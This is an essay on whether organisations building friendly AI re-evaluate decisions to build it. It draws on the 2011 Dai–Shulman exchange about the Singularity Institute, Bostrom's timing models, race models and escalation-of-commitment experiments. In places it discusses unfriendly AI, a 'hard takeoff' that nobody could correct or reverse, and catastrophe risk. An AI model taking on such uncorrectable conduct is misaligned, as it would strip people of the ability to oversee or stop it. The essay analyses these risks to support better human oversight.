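# Whether organisations building friendly AI will re-evaluate their decisions, and how to make sure they do

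## The worry about the Singularity Institute and where it applies now

Friendly AI is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) whose goals are compatible with human interests. An AGI is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of intellectual work. An unfriendly AI is an AGI whose goals are not compatible with human interests. This includes a system that has no malice but very competently pursues some harmless-sounding goal with no regard for what people need. The usage comes from the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) treated "Friendly" as another word for benevolent and described the design he thought a benevolent AI would need. Most researchers now call the problem of building such an AI "alignment".

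In 2000 Yudkowsky and two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American charity that changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. According to MIRI's history, the founders at first wanted to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Over the next few years Yudkowsky concluded that getting such a machine to share human values would be a problem in its own right, and the institute then turned most of its research to it.

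The Singularity Institute intended to build AI itself. When it began to take donations in April 2001, Yudkowsky (2001) announced that its long-term purpose was to design, develop and teach a "seed AI", a program that could become more intelligent by understanding and rewriting itself. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* takes the official mission from the tax forms, where from 2000 to 2006 it was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". From 2010 the mission put more emphasis on theory and on building a research community, but under the 2013 version the institute would still make a smarter-than-human intelligence itself "as necessary". The institute also did some practical work, on a small scale. In 2008 its grant helped to found OpenCog, an open-source AGI project under Ben Goertzel, then the institute's director of research. The institute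 later played OpenCog down, and Goertzel stepped down in 2010.

In early 2011 the Singularity Institute's project to build a Friendly AI was little more than an intention. Holden Karnofsky (2011) of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who published a critique of the institute a year later, interviewed its staff that February. They told him that the institute spent about $500,000 a year in total and had received $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. They said they were still laying the groundwork for the project, which could cost several million dollars a year once that groundwork and the right team were in place. They described their mission as ultimately making sure that somebody built a Friendly AI before anybody built an unfriendly one.

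They also told Karnofsky that outsiders might see little of the work, because publishing knowledge that helps people build AGI in general could help the wrong project and defeat the purpose. Yudkowsky similarly pictured success as a group small enough to contain no defector holding the crucial understanding and then building the machine. Such a project would leave very few people in a position to object to it.

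### Dai's comment and Shulman's answer

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, raised the difficulty with the institute in November 2011 on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky had started. He was talking to Carl Shulman, a researcher the institute had hired that summer. Shulman had just written that, given abundant funding, he was fairly confident he could assemble a team of "pretty competent researchers" over time from people he already knew. He was less sure of recruiting many world-class people, and mentioned for comparison that the Manhattan Project had employed 21 past or future Nobel laureates.

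Dai asked how talented a team would have to be for its attempt to build a Friendly AI to do more expected good than harm, and said he was not convinced that even a world-class team would be talented enough. To keep the question simple, he considered only the direct harms and left out what else the money and people might have achieved. The team might accidentally create an unfriendly AI while experimenting to understand AGI better. It might complete what it believed was a Friendly AI, but with a mistake in the philosophy, theory or code that made it unfriendly. It might also leak advances that let somebody else build an unfriendly AI, or start an arms race.

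Dai worried that if the institute ever had the money and the team, it would go ahead "without adequate analysis of the costs and benefits", or "without continuously reevaluating the decision in light of new information". He asked Shulman whether the concern was reasonable.

These two fears are separate, because an organisation can analyse its decision well and still fail to revisit it. Suppose a team does an honest analysis and concludes, correctly given what it knows, that it should build. Three years later a safer approach turns up elsewhere, or the team's main safety argument fails, and nobody reopens the question because everybody considers it settled. Later in the same exchange, Dai gave an example of how this could happen. He feared that a team would prove its design safe and that the proof, or the formal definition of safety in it, would turn out to be wrong. Cryptographers make that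 kind of mistake with security proofs even after decades of practice, and he expected proofs about AGI to be even more error-prone. A cost–benefit analysis based on such a proof would look excellent until somebody found the error.

Conversely, a team could start rashly and correct its mistakes through good reviews later, but the harms on Dai's list make this less likely. Nobody can take back a leaked discovery, a team that has set off a race cannot end it by dropping out, and a sufficiently capable unfriendly AI may leave nobody able to review anything. So a review helps only if it comes before the harm, and a team that starts without analysis does not know how long it has.

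Shulman replied that this was "certainly" a reasonable concern "from a distance". He wrote that people at the institute did try to estimate and reduce the risks Dai had named, and did look into alternatives to building a Friendly AI. His personal sense was that these efforts had been reasonable but needed strengthening as the research team grew. He doubted that scientific talent was the right thing to focus on, because more talented people are more likely to bring about both good and bad outcomes. He put more weight on how well a team reasons, what motivates its members, how the institution around them works, and whether they test the theory of Friendly AI before they write code. For the future, he relied largely on choosing colleagues who would be ready to re-evaluate their decisions.

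That answer is candid and concedes a good deal, but it leaves an outsider about as worried as before. "From a distance" suggests that a closer look would ease the worry, but donors and forum readers could not take one. Dai asked whether anyone had posted the institute's estimates of these risks, and Shulman did not point to any in his next reply. Dai proposed that the institute publish the reasons behind every major strategic decision and the metrics by which it judged its initiatives. He suggested publishing board minutes as one way to do this, which the leadership resisted.

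A few weeks later Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's new executive director, took a public question about what events would make the institute fundamentally rethink its goals, which was close to Dai's second fear. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, he gave three examples. Discoveries might show that AI was a long way off and that catastrophic biological terrorism was only a decade or two away. Other organisations might do the institute's work better and on a larger scale, in which case it should fold and hand over its staff and donors. Or the movement for effective charity might grow so fast that the institute should leave outreach to it and perhaps keep only a core Friendly AI team.

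Muehlhauser deserves credit for his willingness to close the institute down, which few directors volunteer in their first weeks. But in all his examples, news from outside shows that effort would do more good elsewhere. None describes the discovery Dai was worried about, that the institute's own attempt to build a Friendly AI had become more dangerous than not trying. Dai also asked about routes to a good outcome other than building a Friendly AI. Muehlhauser answered that the institute was not relying on that approach alone and planned more research on the alternatives. He added that most of the work done so far was unpublished because there weren't enough people to write it up.

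### What re-evaluation requires

Re-evaluation means asking again whether a project should continue, and being willing to answer no. Changing how the work is done does not count. The institute changed its methods readily. In July 2001 it launched Flare, a programming language meant to help with building a superhuman AI, and by 2003 it had cancelled it. The staff told Karnofsky that Yudkowsky had decided Flare was the wrong problem to be solving. This was a real decision to stop something, but it did not address whether the institute should be trying to build an AI at all. An organisation can make many such corrections, and feel open-minded for making them, without asking whether it should continue.

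To ask that question properly an organisation needs five things:

- A recorded reason for the original decision. Without one, nobody can tell which later fact would count against the project, and its supporters can replace a reason that has failed with a fresh one.
- A source of new information, such as test results, news of what rivals are doing, or criticism from people with no stake in the project.
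- An occasion to look at that information: a date in the calendar, or an event that obliges somebody to stop and read it.
- A rule for what counts as enough. Bad news tends to arrive in small pieces, and each piece taken alone is too small to justify stopping.
- Someone able to stop the work, which takes formal authority and also the nerve to use it when colleagues, donors or investors want to carry on.

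If any one of these is missing, the others may not work. A team may meet every quarter and read results from excellent tests, yet carry on by default because nobody said beforehand how bad a result would have to be for them to stop. A board may have full legal power to halt a project but never learn the fact that would have made it do so.

In late 2011, the Singularity Institute had parts of most of them. It had reasons, but Muehlhauser told Dai that they were scattered across dozens of conversations, mostly outside board meetings. The institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) included work to estimate the prospects for AGI and to model how machine intelligence might suddenly take off, but nothing under its three core strategies called for estimating the danger from the institute's own future project. The plan set priorities for 2011–2012, so there was at least a natural time to reconsider. The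 closest thing to a rule was Muehlhauser's three examples, which had no thresholds. The board had the power to stop, and the institute planned to enlarge it until it had five independent members.

The Singularity Institute was a charity running on half a million dollars a year with no AGI project under way, so it had no urgent need for rules about halting one. But such rules are arguably easiest to write at that stage, before anyone's salary or reputation depends on the project continuing.

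### The organisations the question concerns now

Dai's worry was conditional on the institute having abundant money and a strong team, which it never had on the scale its staff had in mind. MIRI's own history describes mathematical research, workshops and, from 2023, public campaigning, but no attempt to build a Friendly AI. By 2020 its leaders had become pessimistic that their research would succeed in time. They now say that their efforts failed, that AI companies are on course to build smarter-than-human AI before anyone has solved alignment, and that the only reasonable response is to stop all AI development until someone does.

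The condition does hold for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable AI systems and sell access to them, and for Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 to build safe superintelligent AI. These companies differ from a small charity in ways that affect every item in the list above. In 2024 MIRI took in $1.53 million and spent $6.51 million, according to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a summary of its tax filings. Its net assets of about $15 million could cover that loss for about three years, and it owed no investor a return. A company that halts a major project gives up current or future sales, still has to pay for the computers it has ordered, and may lose staff who hold its shares. Its rivals carry on, so its managers can argue, sometimes correctly, that stopping alone would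 badly hurt the company and make the world little safer. Dai listed starting an arms race among the harms a project might do, and these companies can already cite competition as a reason to continue. They do have one advantage over the institute of 2011, which had mostly arguments to go on. They can test working systems, and with each new model they can reconsider whether to build the next.

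## Weighing whether to build an AI, and when to weigh it again

A team that might be able to build an AGI has at least four options: build now, wait and learn something first, put its money and people into something else, or decide never to build and perhaps try to talk others out of it. To compare these, the team has to estimate how the world would turn out under each one, including what other developers would do in the meantime. Dai counted only the direct harms when he put his question to Shulman, which is fine for a forum comment but would not be enough for a real decision.

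It is easy to leave out an option when weighing whether to build an AI. In a related exchange on LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov, a regular contributor, argued for open research on Friendly AI, though he accepted that it might raise the chance of an unfriendly AI within any given number of years. He put the chance that nobody would ever solve the problem at about 95% if people worked on it before whole brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain on a computer) arrived, and at about 97% if they did not. Dai objected that Nesov had considered only one way to succeed, and that open research might bring an unfriendly AI sooner, before emulated or enhanced humans had a chance to handle the problem better.

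Nesov agreed that it would be right to sacrifice the earlier attempt for the later one if the later one had a decent chance, but he thought its chance was tiny too. So they disagreed only about how likely the later attempt was to succeed, and Nesov's case depended on a gap of two percentage points between figures he was quoting from memory. The Singularity Institute had published no better figures, since it never met its own goal of estimating AI risk.

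### Ability, disaster and faulty proofs

When Shulman doubted that talent was the right thing to focus on, Dai asked him to suppose that the team had got everything else right. He then sketched a chart of how the team's ability would affect its chances of producing a Friendly AI, an unfriendly AI, or nothing. The chart was meant to show only the rough shapes of the curves. A weak team most likely produces nothing, because it cannot build an AGI. A better team is more likely to finish one, but making an AGI work may take less skill than giving it the right goals, so the chance of an unfriendly AI also rises. Dai drew that chance peaking at around world-class talent. If he was right, a project could become more dangerous for years as it hired better people.

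Shulman replied that a team with everything else right would demand very high standards of proof and know its own limits and biases. He wrote that a main purpose of keeping the team small was to have people who could really abandon a design they could not show to be safe, which Yudkowsky called "halt, melt, and catch fire". Shulman expected such a team to shift a large share of the probability from "unfriendly AI" to "nothing". He added that this was something to aim for when assembling a team, though nobody could guarantee it.

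Shulman's answer works only for mistakes that the team notices. Dai was more afraid of the ones it would miss, such as an error in a safety proof. Cryptographers still make errors like this in their own proofs. Another reader asked why he compared Friendly AI with cryptography, when proofs that an algorithm is correct seem to fail much less often. Dai replied that people can run algorithms and weed out the bad ones before trying to prove anything, and that "correct" is easier to define than "secure". Anyone can test a sorting program on a million lists, and everyone agrees on what a sorted list is, but a code that has survived a million attacks may still fall to a cleverer one. Dai thought Friendliness would be even harder than security to test and to define.

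Kaj Sotala and a co-author made a related criticism in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*. They argued that even if the institute's theory were perfect, the working system would contain compromises and errors that the proof did not cover. In the discussion below the essay, a research assistant in cryptography recalled a theorem from a major peer-reviewed journal that was found to be false when a student tried to implement it for a thesis. This one anecdote doesn't show how often such errors occur, but it would be terrible to discover an error in an AGI this way, by putting the theorem to use.

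Others in the discussion suggested several layers of protection, so that a flaw in one would not be fatal. Yudkowsky thought these worth having mainly as alarms, which might reveal that an approach was unsafe early enough for the team to abandon it. But he expected people to patch the fault that had set off the alarm and announce that the AI was back on track. They would then have corrected the work without re-evaluating it. Shulman seems right that a willingness to stop can prevent disasters, but how many it prevents depends on how well the team's tests detect problems.

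### What it is worth to learn before building

The value of information is how much learning something before making a decision improves the expected result. For somebody deciding alone, free information cannot make the expected result worse, because they can always ignore it. The information has no value if no possible finding would change what they do.

Learning before acting matters more when the action is irreversible. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area. If people leave it alone this year, they can still develop it next year, but they cannot undo the development. So anyone who expects to learn more about the area's worth should develop it only if the return is more than barely positive, even if they do not mind risk. Economists call the value of keeping such a choice open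 option value. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck (1994), in *Investment under Uncertainty*, applied the idea to companies. A firm that can delay an investment holds an option, and it should count losing that option as a cost of investing.

Irreversibility can also be a reason to hurry. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discussed whether it was too early to work on AI safety tools. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped to build Skype, compared the work to defusing a bomb. He worried about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI becomes vastly more capable than people almost overnight, because nobody could correct or reverse it. Karnofsky answered that people might know too little about the bomb to help the bomb squad. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic and was also on the call, suggested that the actions people associated with defusing the bomb might be the ones most likely to set it off.

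Option value supports Tallinn's position on cheap research that people can drop later, but it supports waiting on the decision to build an AI. Nesov similarly argued that people would know more later about whether to build one, so they could postpone that decision and do the research in the meantime. Dai doubted that research and the decision to build would stay so separate because, he wrote, research gathers momentum. He had begun to suspect that work on decision theory was dangerous, and was having trouble getting even himself to stop.

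An invented example shows how much a test can be worth. Suppose that a safe AI is worth +100, an unsafe one −200, and building none 0. The team thinks its design has a 0.7 chance of being safe. Waiting a year subtracts 5 but gives the team time to run a test that catches 80% of unsafe designs and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones.

| Policy | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Never build | | 0 |
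| Build now | 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 | 10 |
| Wait, test, and build only if the design passes | 0.63 × 100 − 0.06 × 200 − 5 | 46 |
| Wait, test, and build whatever the result | 10 − 5 | 5 |

Here 0.63 is the chance that the design is safe and passes (0.7 × 0.9), and 0.06 is the chance that it is unsafe and passes anyway (0.3 × 0.2). Before subtracting its cost, the test adds 41 to the value of the decision. A team that runs the test and ignores the result gets none of that value but still bears the cost, so it does worse than a team that never tested, although it would probably look more responsible.

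The example also suggests when to weigh the decision again. Building now breaks even when the chance of safety is two thirds, so the team's estimate of 70% only narrowly favours building. If a disappointing experiment lowers that estimate to 65%, the team should no longer build. A team at 95% would need much worse news to change its decision. A team should therefore work out its break-even point in advance, then reconsider whenever it learns something that could move its estimate across that point, and again before any step it cannot take back.

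Dai's point about proofs applies here too. Suppose the team believes its test catches 80% of unsafe designs when it really catches 50%. Following the test's result is then worth 28, still better than building without testing. But a design that passes has a 19% chance of being unsafe, while the team thinks the chance is 9%. If the test caught fewer than 20% of unsafe designs, the team would do better to build without it.

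Two people can agree on all of these probabilities and still disagree about whether to build. Someone who thinks an unsafe AI is ten times as bad, at −2,000, would value building now at −530 and obeying the test at −62. For them, never building is best unless the test catches more than about 90% of unsafe designs.

The calculation so far assumes that nobody else is building an AI. Suppose instead that a rival builds first during the year's wait with probability *h*, and that its AI has an expected value of −50. The wait subtracts 5 whether or not this happens, so waiting is worth −5 + 51(1 − *h*) − 50*h*, or 46 − 101*h*. That is more than 10 only if *h* is below about 36%.

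This threshold depends heavily on how bad the team thinks its rival is. If the rival's AI would be no worse than the team's own untested one, at +10, waiting is better unless *h* is above about 88%. If the rival's AI would certainly be unsafe, at −200, the threshold falls to 14%. A team with a low enough opinion of its competitors can therefore justify skipping almost any test, and how bad they are is also the estimate the team is least likely to make impartially. This matters when AI companies cite competition as a reason to continue.

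### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

In the example, the team learns by spending a year on a test, but people may discover some of an AI's harms only by using it. Economists who have modelled how fast society should adopt a risky technology reach opposite conclusions, largely because they make different assumptions about how people learn of its harms.

Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, summarises two of these models. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) assume that society learns about a technology's risks over time, and find that it should adopt the technology gradually. Joshua Gans (2025) assumes that people learn from adoption itself, and finds that this generally favours adopting faster. In both cases, a slow start delays the benefits but limits the damage done before people know about the harms. It also delays that knowledge if harms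 come to light only through use, but not if they emerge over time however few people use the technology.

Gans's argument is persuasive for harms that people can notice and correct, such as software that unfairly rejects job applicants. It is much weaker for the harms on Dai's list, which are mostly irreversible. A company can face both kinds at once. It may have a good reason to release a modest system widely and see what goes wrong, but no comparable reason to hurry towards a system it could not switch off.

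*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by waiting and learning by doing in one model. In each period a firm chooses how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale back down. A bad outcome may hurt society more than the firm, or the firm may capture more of the gains from a good one. Going slowly keeps open the option of halting later if bad news arrives. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee from an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the technology can grow in each period and is adjusted as evidence comes in. If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, this is also the only such policy that the regulator would never have reason to abandon partway through.

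This is quite close to a mathematical version of the continuous re-evaluation Dai wanted, except that somebody outside the project sets the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo gave one reason for this in an earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024). The laboratories that know most about a technology often disagree with regulators about how far to develop it, so they have little incentive to report their beliefs truthfully. If so, outsiders would have trouble trusting even an excellent cost–benefit analysis from a company. The speed limit needs a regulator who can see how far the technology has advanced and can enforce the limit. The model also has only one firm, so it doesn't account for work moving elsewhere to escape the limit.

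### Bostrom's case for a short pause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers when to launch a superintelligent AI, counting only the interests of people alive now. In his simplest model, they can expect to live another 40 years without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it if it doesn't kill everyone, because he assumes it would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that the AI kills everyone, launching at once beats never launching when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

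This number is so high mainly because of the assumed 1,400 years of life. If a successful launch gave people only 20 extra years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. If *p* is the risk of launching today, *r* is the rate at which research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, the best time to wait is

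*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if this comes out negative. Suppose the risk is 20% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. A year's wait lowers the risk by about two percentage points. During that year about 2.5% of people die, and a launch at the start would have killed a fifth of them anyway, so the cost of waiting is also about two points. The two nearly cancel, and the best wait is only about eight months. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give 9.4 years if the initial risk is 50%, and no wait at all if it is 5%. Very slow safety progress usually favours an early launch too, because waiting then achieves little.

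In a more elaborate version, safety research speeds up once an AGI-capable system exists, because researchers can study the system itself. In one scenario, the system is five years away. Once it exists, safety work cuts the risk by 70% a year for about four months, by 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. If the initial risk is 20%, the best pause before launch is a little over nine months. Bostrom sums up the policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly and then being ready to slow down before full deployment.

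This depends on when the danger arises. In Bostrom's models the AI's own risk of catastrophe comes at launch, so a team can build the system and study it before launching it. But Dai's first example of a direct harm was a team accidentally creating an unfriendly AI while experimenting, and a pause after that would come too late. Gan's model includes this possibility as a "step risk" that comes with each gain in capability, because training a stronger system is itself dangerous. It also includes a "state risk" that builds up with each month at a given level. Slowing down gives safety research more time to reduce both risks, but it also lengthens exposure to the state risk.

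Bostrom also considers safety tests. The team does not know how dangerous its system is, so it starts by treating seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely. It runs a new test each time safety work has reduced the risk by another fifth, and a system with a 30% risk, for example, fails a test 30% of the time. In one scenario, testing delays the average launch from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another, it brings the average launch forward from 6.3 to 4.2 years but raises the risk slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%. Testing raises expected utility in all eight scenarios, but never by more than 3.6%. Bostrom attributes the small gains partly to his assumption that tests are infrequent and rather insensitive.

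He concludes that once tests exist, a team should choose a policy that responds to evidence rather than a single best launch date. He adds that the tests help only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on them, and the team in the invented example did not meet this condition.

The strongest objection is that Bostrom gives no weight to people who have not been born. A year's delay means lives lost now, but human extinction would also prevent every later generation. If those generations count for much, even a small reduction in risk could be worth decades of waiting. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that very long delays could in theory be best from an impersonal point of view. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves that analysis for future work. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom says he would not argue that its moral stance is the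 correct one. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, and finds that position abhorrent in the present circumstances.

The people in charge of a project may have personal reasons to launch early. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even riskier gambles. So an elderly founder who hopes to live for centuries could do the calculation honestly and still launch much too early for everybody else.

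### When rivals can see one another

Bostrom thinks a relatively attractive way to pause is for the front-runner to use part of its lead for extra precautions. This pause needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he thinks it is unclear who is ahead now, and he estimates any lead at a few months. In the invented example, a company with such a short lead would have to assume a high *h* if it waited a whole year.

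Developers may not face so stark a choice between waiting and racing, because they can also do more safety research without slowing down. Gan models a lab that divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and paying customers. A regulator limits how much service customers lose and lets no capability arrive more than 12 months late, a limit that represents pressure from a rival. In a scenario that starts with a 75% chance of catastrophe, taking computing power from customers, and using relatively more of it early, cuts that chance to 51% without delaying capabilities. If the starting chance is 25%, it falls to 14%. These figures depend on assumed risks and an assumed return on safety research, and on most views a project with a 51% chance of catastrophe should not go ahead. But the figures do show that having no time to wait is a poor excuse for not trying to learn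 more.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models rival teams racing to build the first AI. Carl Shulman had answered Dai two years before. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI. That AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

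A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's safe AI is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

Take two teams with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2. If neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, both take full precautions and the risk of disaster is zero. If each team knows only its own capability, the formulas give a risk of 33%. If both capabilities are public, the risk is 42%. A team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to have some chance of winning. When everything is public, the leader cuts its precautions until the other team no longer gains by taking even fewer, so the leader's safety level equals its lead. With a lead of 0.2, it accepts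 an 80% chance of disaster.

More teams usually increase the risk, and less enmity between them reduces it. With five teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, the risk is 60% at full enmity and 20% when enmity is half as strong. More openness can increase the danger, but public information can be safer than private information if enmity is low and skimping on safety gives a team a big advantage.

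When several teams respond to one another, each may use new information sensibly and all may still end up worse off. This does not contradict the rule that free information cannot hurt, because that rule applies to somebody deciding alone.

Teams in this model learn how capable they and their rivals are, but they never discover that a design is more dangerous than they had believed, because every team already knows exactly how much risk it is taking. Teams also cannot drop out, although Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements that would move everyone away from the equilibrium. The model therefore gives a project some reason to keep quiet about how close it is to AGI, but none to withhold evidence that its approach is unsafe.

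## Why project teams carry on, and whether careful hiring prevents it

Intelligent, honest teams can run a safety test and then ignore the result. Psychologists have studied similar behaviour since the 1970s. They call it escalation of commitment, in which people put more into a failing course of action because they have already invested in it or are responsible for it.

### The experiments and how well they hold up

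In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) had 240 business students play an executive whose company was in decline. Some chose which of two divisions should get $10 million for research and development, while the rest read that somebody else had already chosen. All the students then saw how both divisions had done over the next five years and split another $20 million between the two divisions. Students who had personally picked a division that went on to do badly gave it about $13 million on average. In the other three groups, where the chosen division had done well or somebody else had picked it, the average was between $8 million and $10 million.

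An executive can have good reasons to put more money into a struggling division, so we can't say that $13 million was too much. But the amount shouldn't depend on who made the first choice, so researchers usually compare people who made that choice with people who inherited it.

Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, looked instead at sunk costs, meaning money already spent that no later decision can recover. They asked 48 people to imagine running a company that had spent $10 million on a plane that radar could not detect. With the project 90% complete, a rival began selling a faster and more economical one. Forty-one said they would spend the rest of the budget to finish their own plane. When Arkes and Blumer described the same choice to 60 other people without the earlier spending, only 10 said they would fund the plane. Later researchers objected that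 experiments like this one do not separate how much people have spent from how close they are to finishing.

In an experiment in the same paper, sixty people buying a theatre season ticket either paid the full $15 or got a discount of $2 or $7, assigned at random. Over the first half of the season, those who had paid full price went to about 4.1 plays and the others to about 3.3, though the difference then faded. Arkes and Blumer also quote a nuclear industry executive who hoped to exploit sunk costs by getting new plants under construction before opponents noticed. He reasoned that nobody sensible would abandon a $2.5 billion building project. An AI company with a half-built data centre faces much the same pressure to continue, whether or not anyone planned it.

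In 2012 Dustin Sleesman and colleagues published a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier research) of more than 160 studies of escalation. They found strong evidence that people escalate more when they have already spent more money or time. But a meta-analysis is only as reliable as the studies it includes, and attempts to repeat Staw's experiment have had mixed results.

Singer and Singer (1986) recreated the condition in which Staw's students had escalated, and saw no escalation. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, gave Staw's scenario to Polish speakers and analysed data from 365 of them. They put more money into whichever project was doing better, and having chosen it themselves made no detectable difference. The sample was larger than Staw's, so the failure to replicate his result deserves some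 weight. However, Staw had asked the students who made the first choice to write down their reasons, and Białek and colleagues left this step out. If people escalate because they feel a need to justify themselves, the omission might matter a lot.

Other attempts gave less clear-cut results. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the Polish failure and a mixed result from 2022. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for Staw from a preregistered experiment, in which the researchers committed to their plan before collecting the data. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, ran a version using the standard methods of experimental economics. Their participants reacted differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss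 and they had made the original investment themselves.

The evidence on sunk costs is also mixed. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had people work to earn a lottery ticket and then offered to swap it for a plainly better one, but 23% kept the worse ticket. About a third of the effect came from people's tendency to value a thing more once they own it. Another team, which Białek and colleagues cite, found a sunk cost effect when people answered questions about imaginary situations, but the reverse effect when the same people made decisions in an experimental task.

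So it would be rash to use Staw's $13 million, or any other single figure, to predict how a project team will behave. The 23% is perhaps a more useful guide, because most people in that experiment took the better ticket but a substantial minority did not. In a small team, a minority that includes the founder may be enough to keep a project going.

### Why good information may not be enough

If escalation happens because people avoid bad news, an AI company could fix much of the problem by making its staff read the results of safety tests. *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm* (Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt, 2012) tested this explanation in experiments. Participants made an investment decision or took over somebody else's, learned that it had gone badly, and could then look for more information before deciding whether to reinvest.

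Across three experiments, people who had made a failed decision searched for information in much the same way as people who had inherited it. But those who had made the decision rated information in favour of reinvesting more highly, and this bias explained part of their greater willingness to put in more money.

Earlier research suggests how this can happen without anyone noticing. People pay more attention to information that conflicts with their views, so they find more faults in it. A safety team might spend two weeks looking for flaws in an alarming test result and ten minutes on a reassuring one, and every flaw it found in the alarming result might be real. If a manager asked whether the team had read all the evidence, the team could truthfully say yes.

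William Boulding, Ruskin Morgan and Richard Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, found something similar in managers deciding whether to withdraw a failing new product. Giving them better information at that point did not solve the problem, because they tended to ignore or distort it. However, Schultze and colleagues cite experiments in which people escalated less after receiving unambiguous information that a project was failing. People seem able to explain away ambiguous news much more easily than a clear failure, which is a problem for AI safety because most of its test results are open to argument.

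### What has made people stop

Two remedies did work on Boulding's managers. One was committing in advance to a stopping rule, a condition under which work must stop or change, and the other was handing the decision to somebody new. Both take the decision away from the person most likely to be biased, because the rule is set before the bad news arrives and a new person has less to defend.

Itamar Simonson and Staw (1992) compared several remedies. In their experiment, people divided a brewer's marketing money between products and then learned that their first choice had done poorly. Setting a minimum target beforehand, with a change of policy if sales fell short, reduced their commitment to the losing product. So did telling them that others would judge how they made the decision rather than how it turned out. Making a bad result less threatening to them personally also helped.

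These last two remedies suggest that how a company treats its managers can affect how they interpret the evidence. If a manager loses a promotion for halting a project, their colleagues learn to argue for continuing. A company could instead reward managers for stopping on good grounds, even if the project might have turned out fine. This is hard because a stopped project leaves no product to show, and colleagues may never find out whether stopping it prevented any harm.

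Some evidence from real organisations supports bringing in a new decision-maker. Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput (1997) followed 132 Californian banks over nine years and found that banks recognised and wrote off more bad loans after turnover among their senior managers. The new managers may have seen the loans more clearly, but they also had a selfish reason to admit the losses early, while they could still blame their predecessors, so the study is weaker evidence about judgement than it first appears.

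A newcomer may also be less impartial than the remedy requires. Schultze and colleagues point out that people who make a choice usually prefer the option they chose, whereas people who inherit one in an experiment often don't. This preference alone can be enough to bias how people read the evidence. Somebody who joins an AI company because they believe in its mission did not make the original decision but does prefer it, so they may read a bad test result much as a founder would.

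 The 2022 replication in FORRT's atlas tested whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation, and FORRT classes its outcome as mixed.

### From product managers to AI projects

Most people in these experiments were students or managers dealing with an imaginary company. They had no shares in it, no colleagues to disappoint and no years of work to lose. An AI company's leaders have all of these, which could make them cling to a project harder than a student would. But they also have more time to think, expert advisers and more to lose from a mistake. So the experiments identify biases worth guarding against, but do not show how common those biases are in AI companies.

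Most escalation experiments also test a single decision to reinvest. An AI company faces that decision again with every new model, and the few studies of repeated decisions have conflicting results about what happens after people first escalate.

A bigger difference is in what "failing" means. In Staw's experiment the bad news was about money, so a manager who stopped could expect to save some. Dai was worried about a project that becomes too dangerous, and such a project may be doing extremely well by every other measure, with improving models, paying customers and eager investors. Its leaders would have to give up a success. Even without any psychological bias, they might carry on because it pays them well, and better decision procedures would not remove that motive.

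Still, writing down a minimum target takes very little effort, and getting a second opinion from somebody outside the project takes only some time. The replications are mixed, so these measures may achieve less than the early experiments suggested, but they would be worth adopting if they prevented one bad decision in a project that could do irreversible harm.

### Choosing people who are ready to re-evaluate

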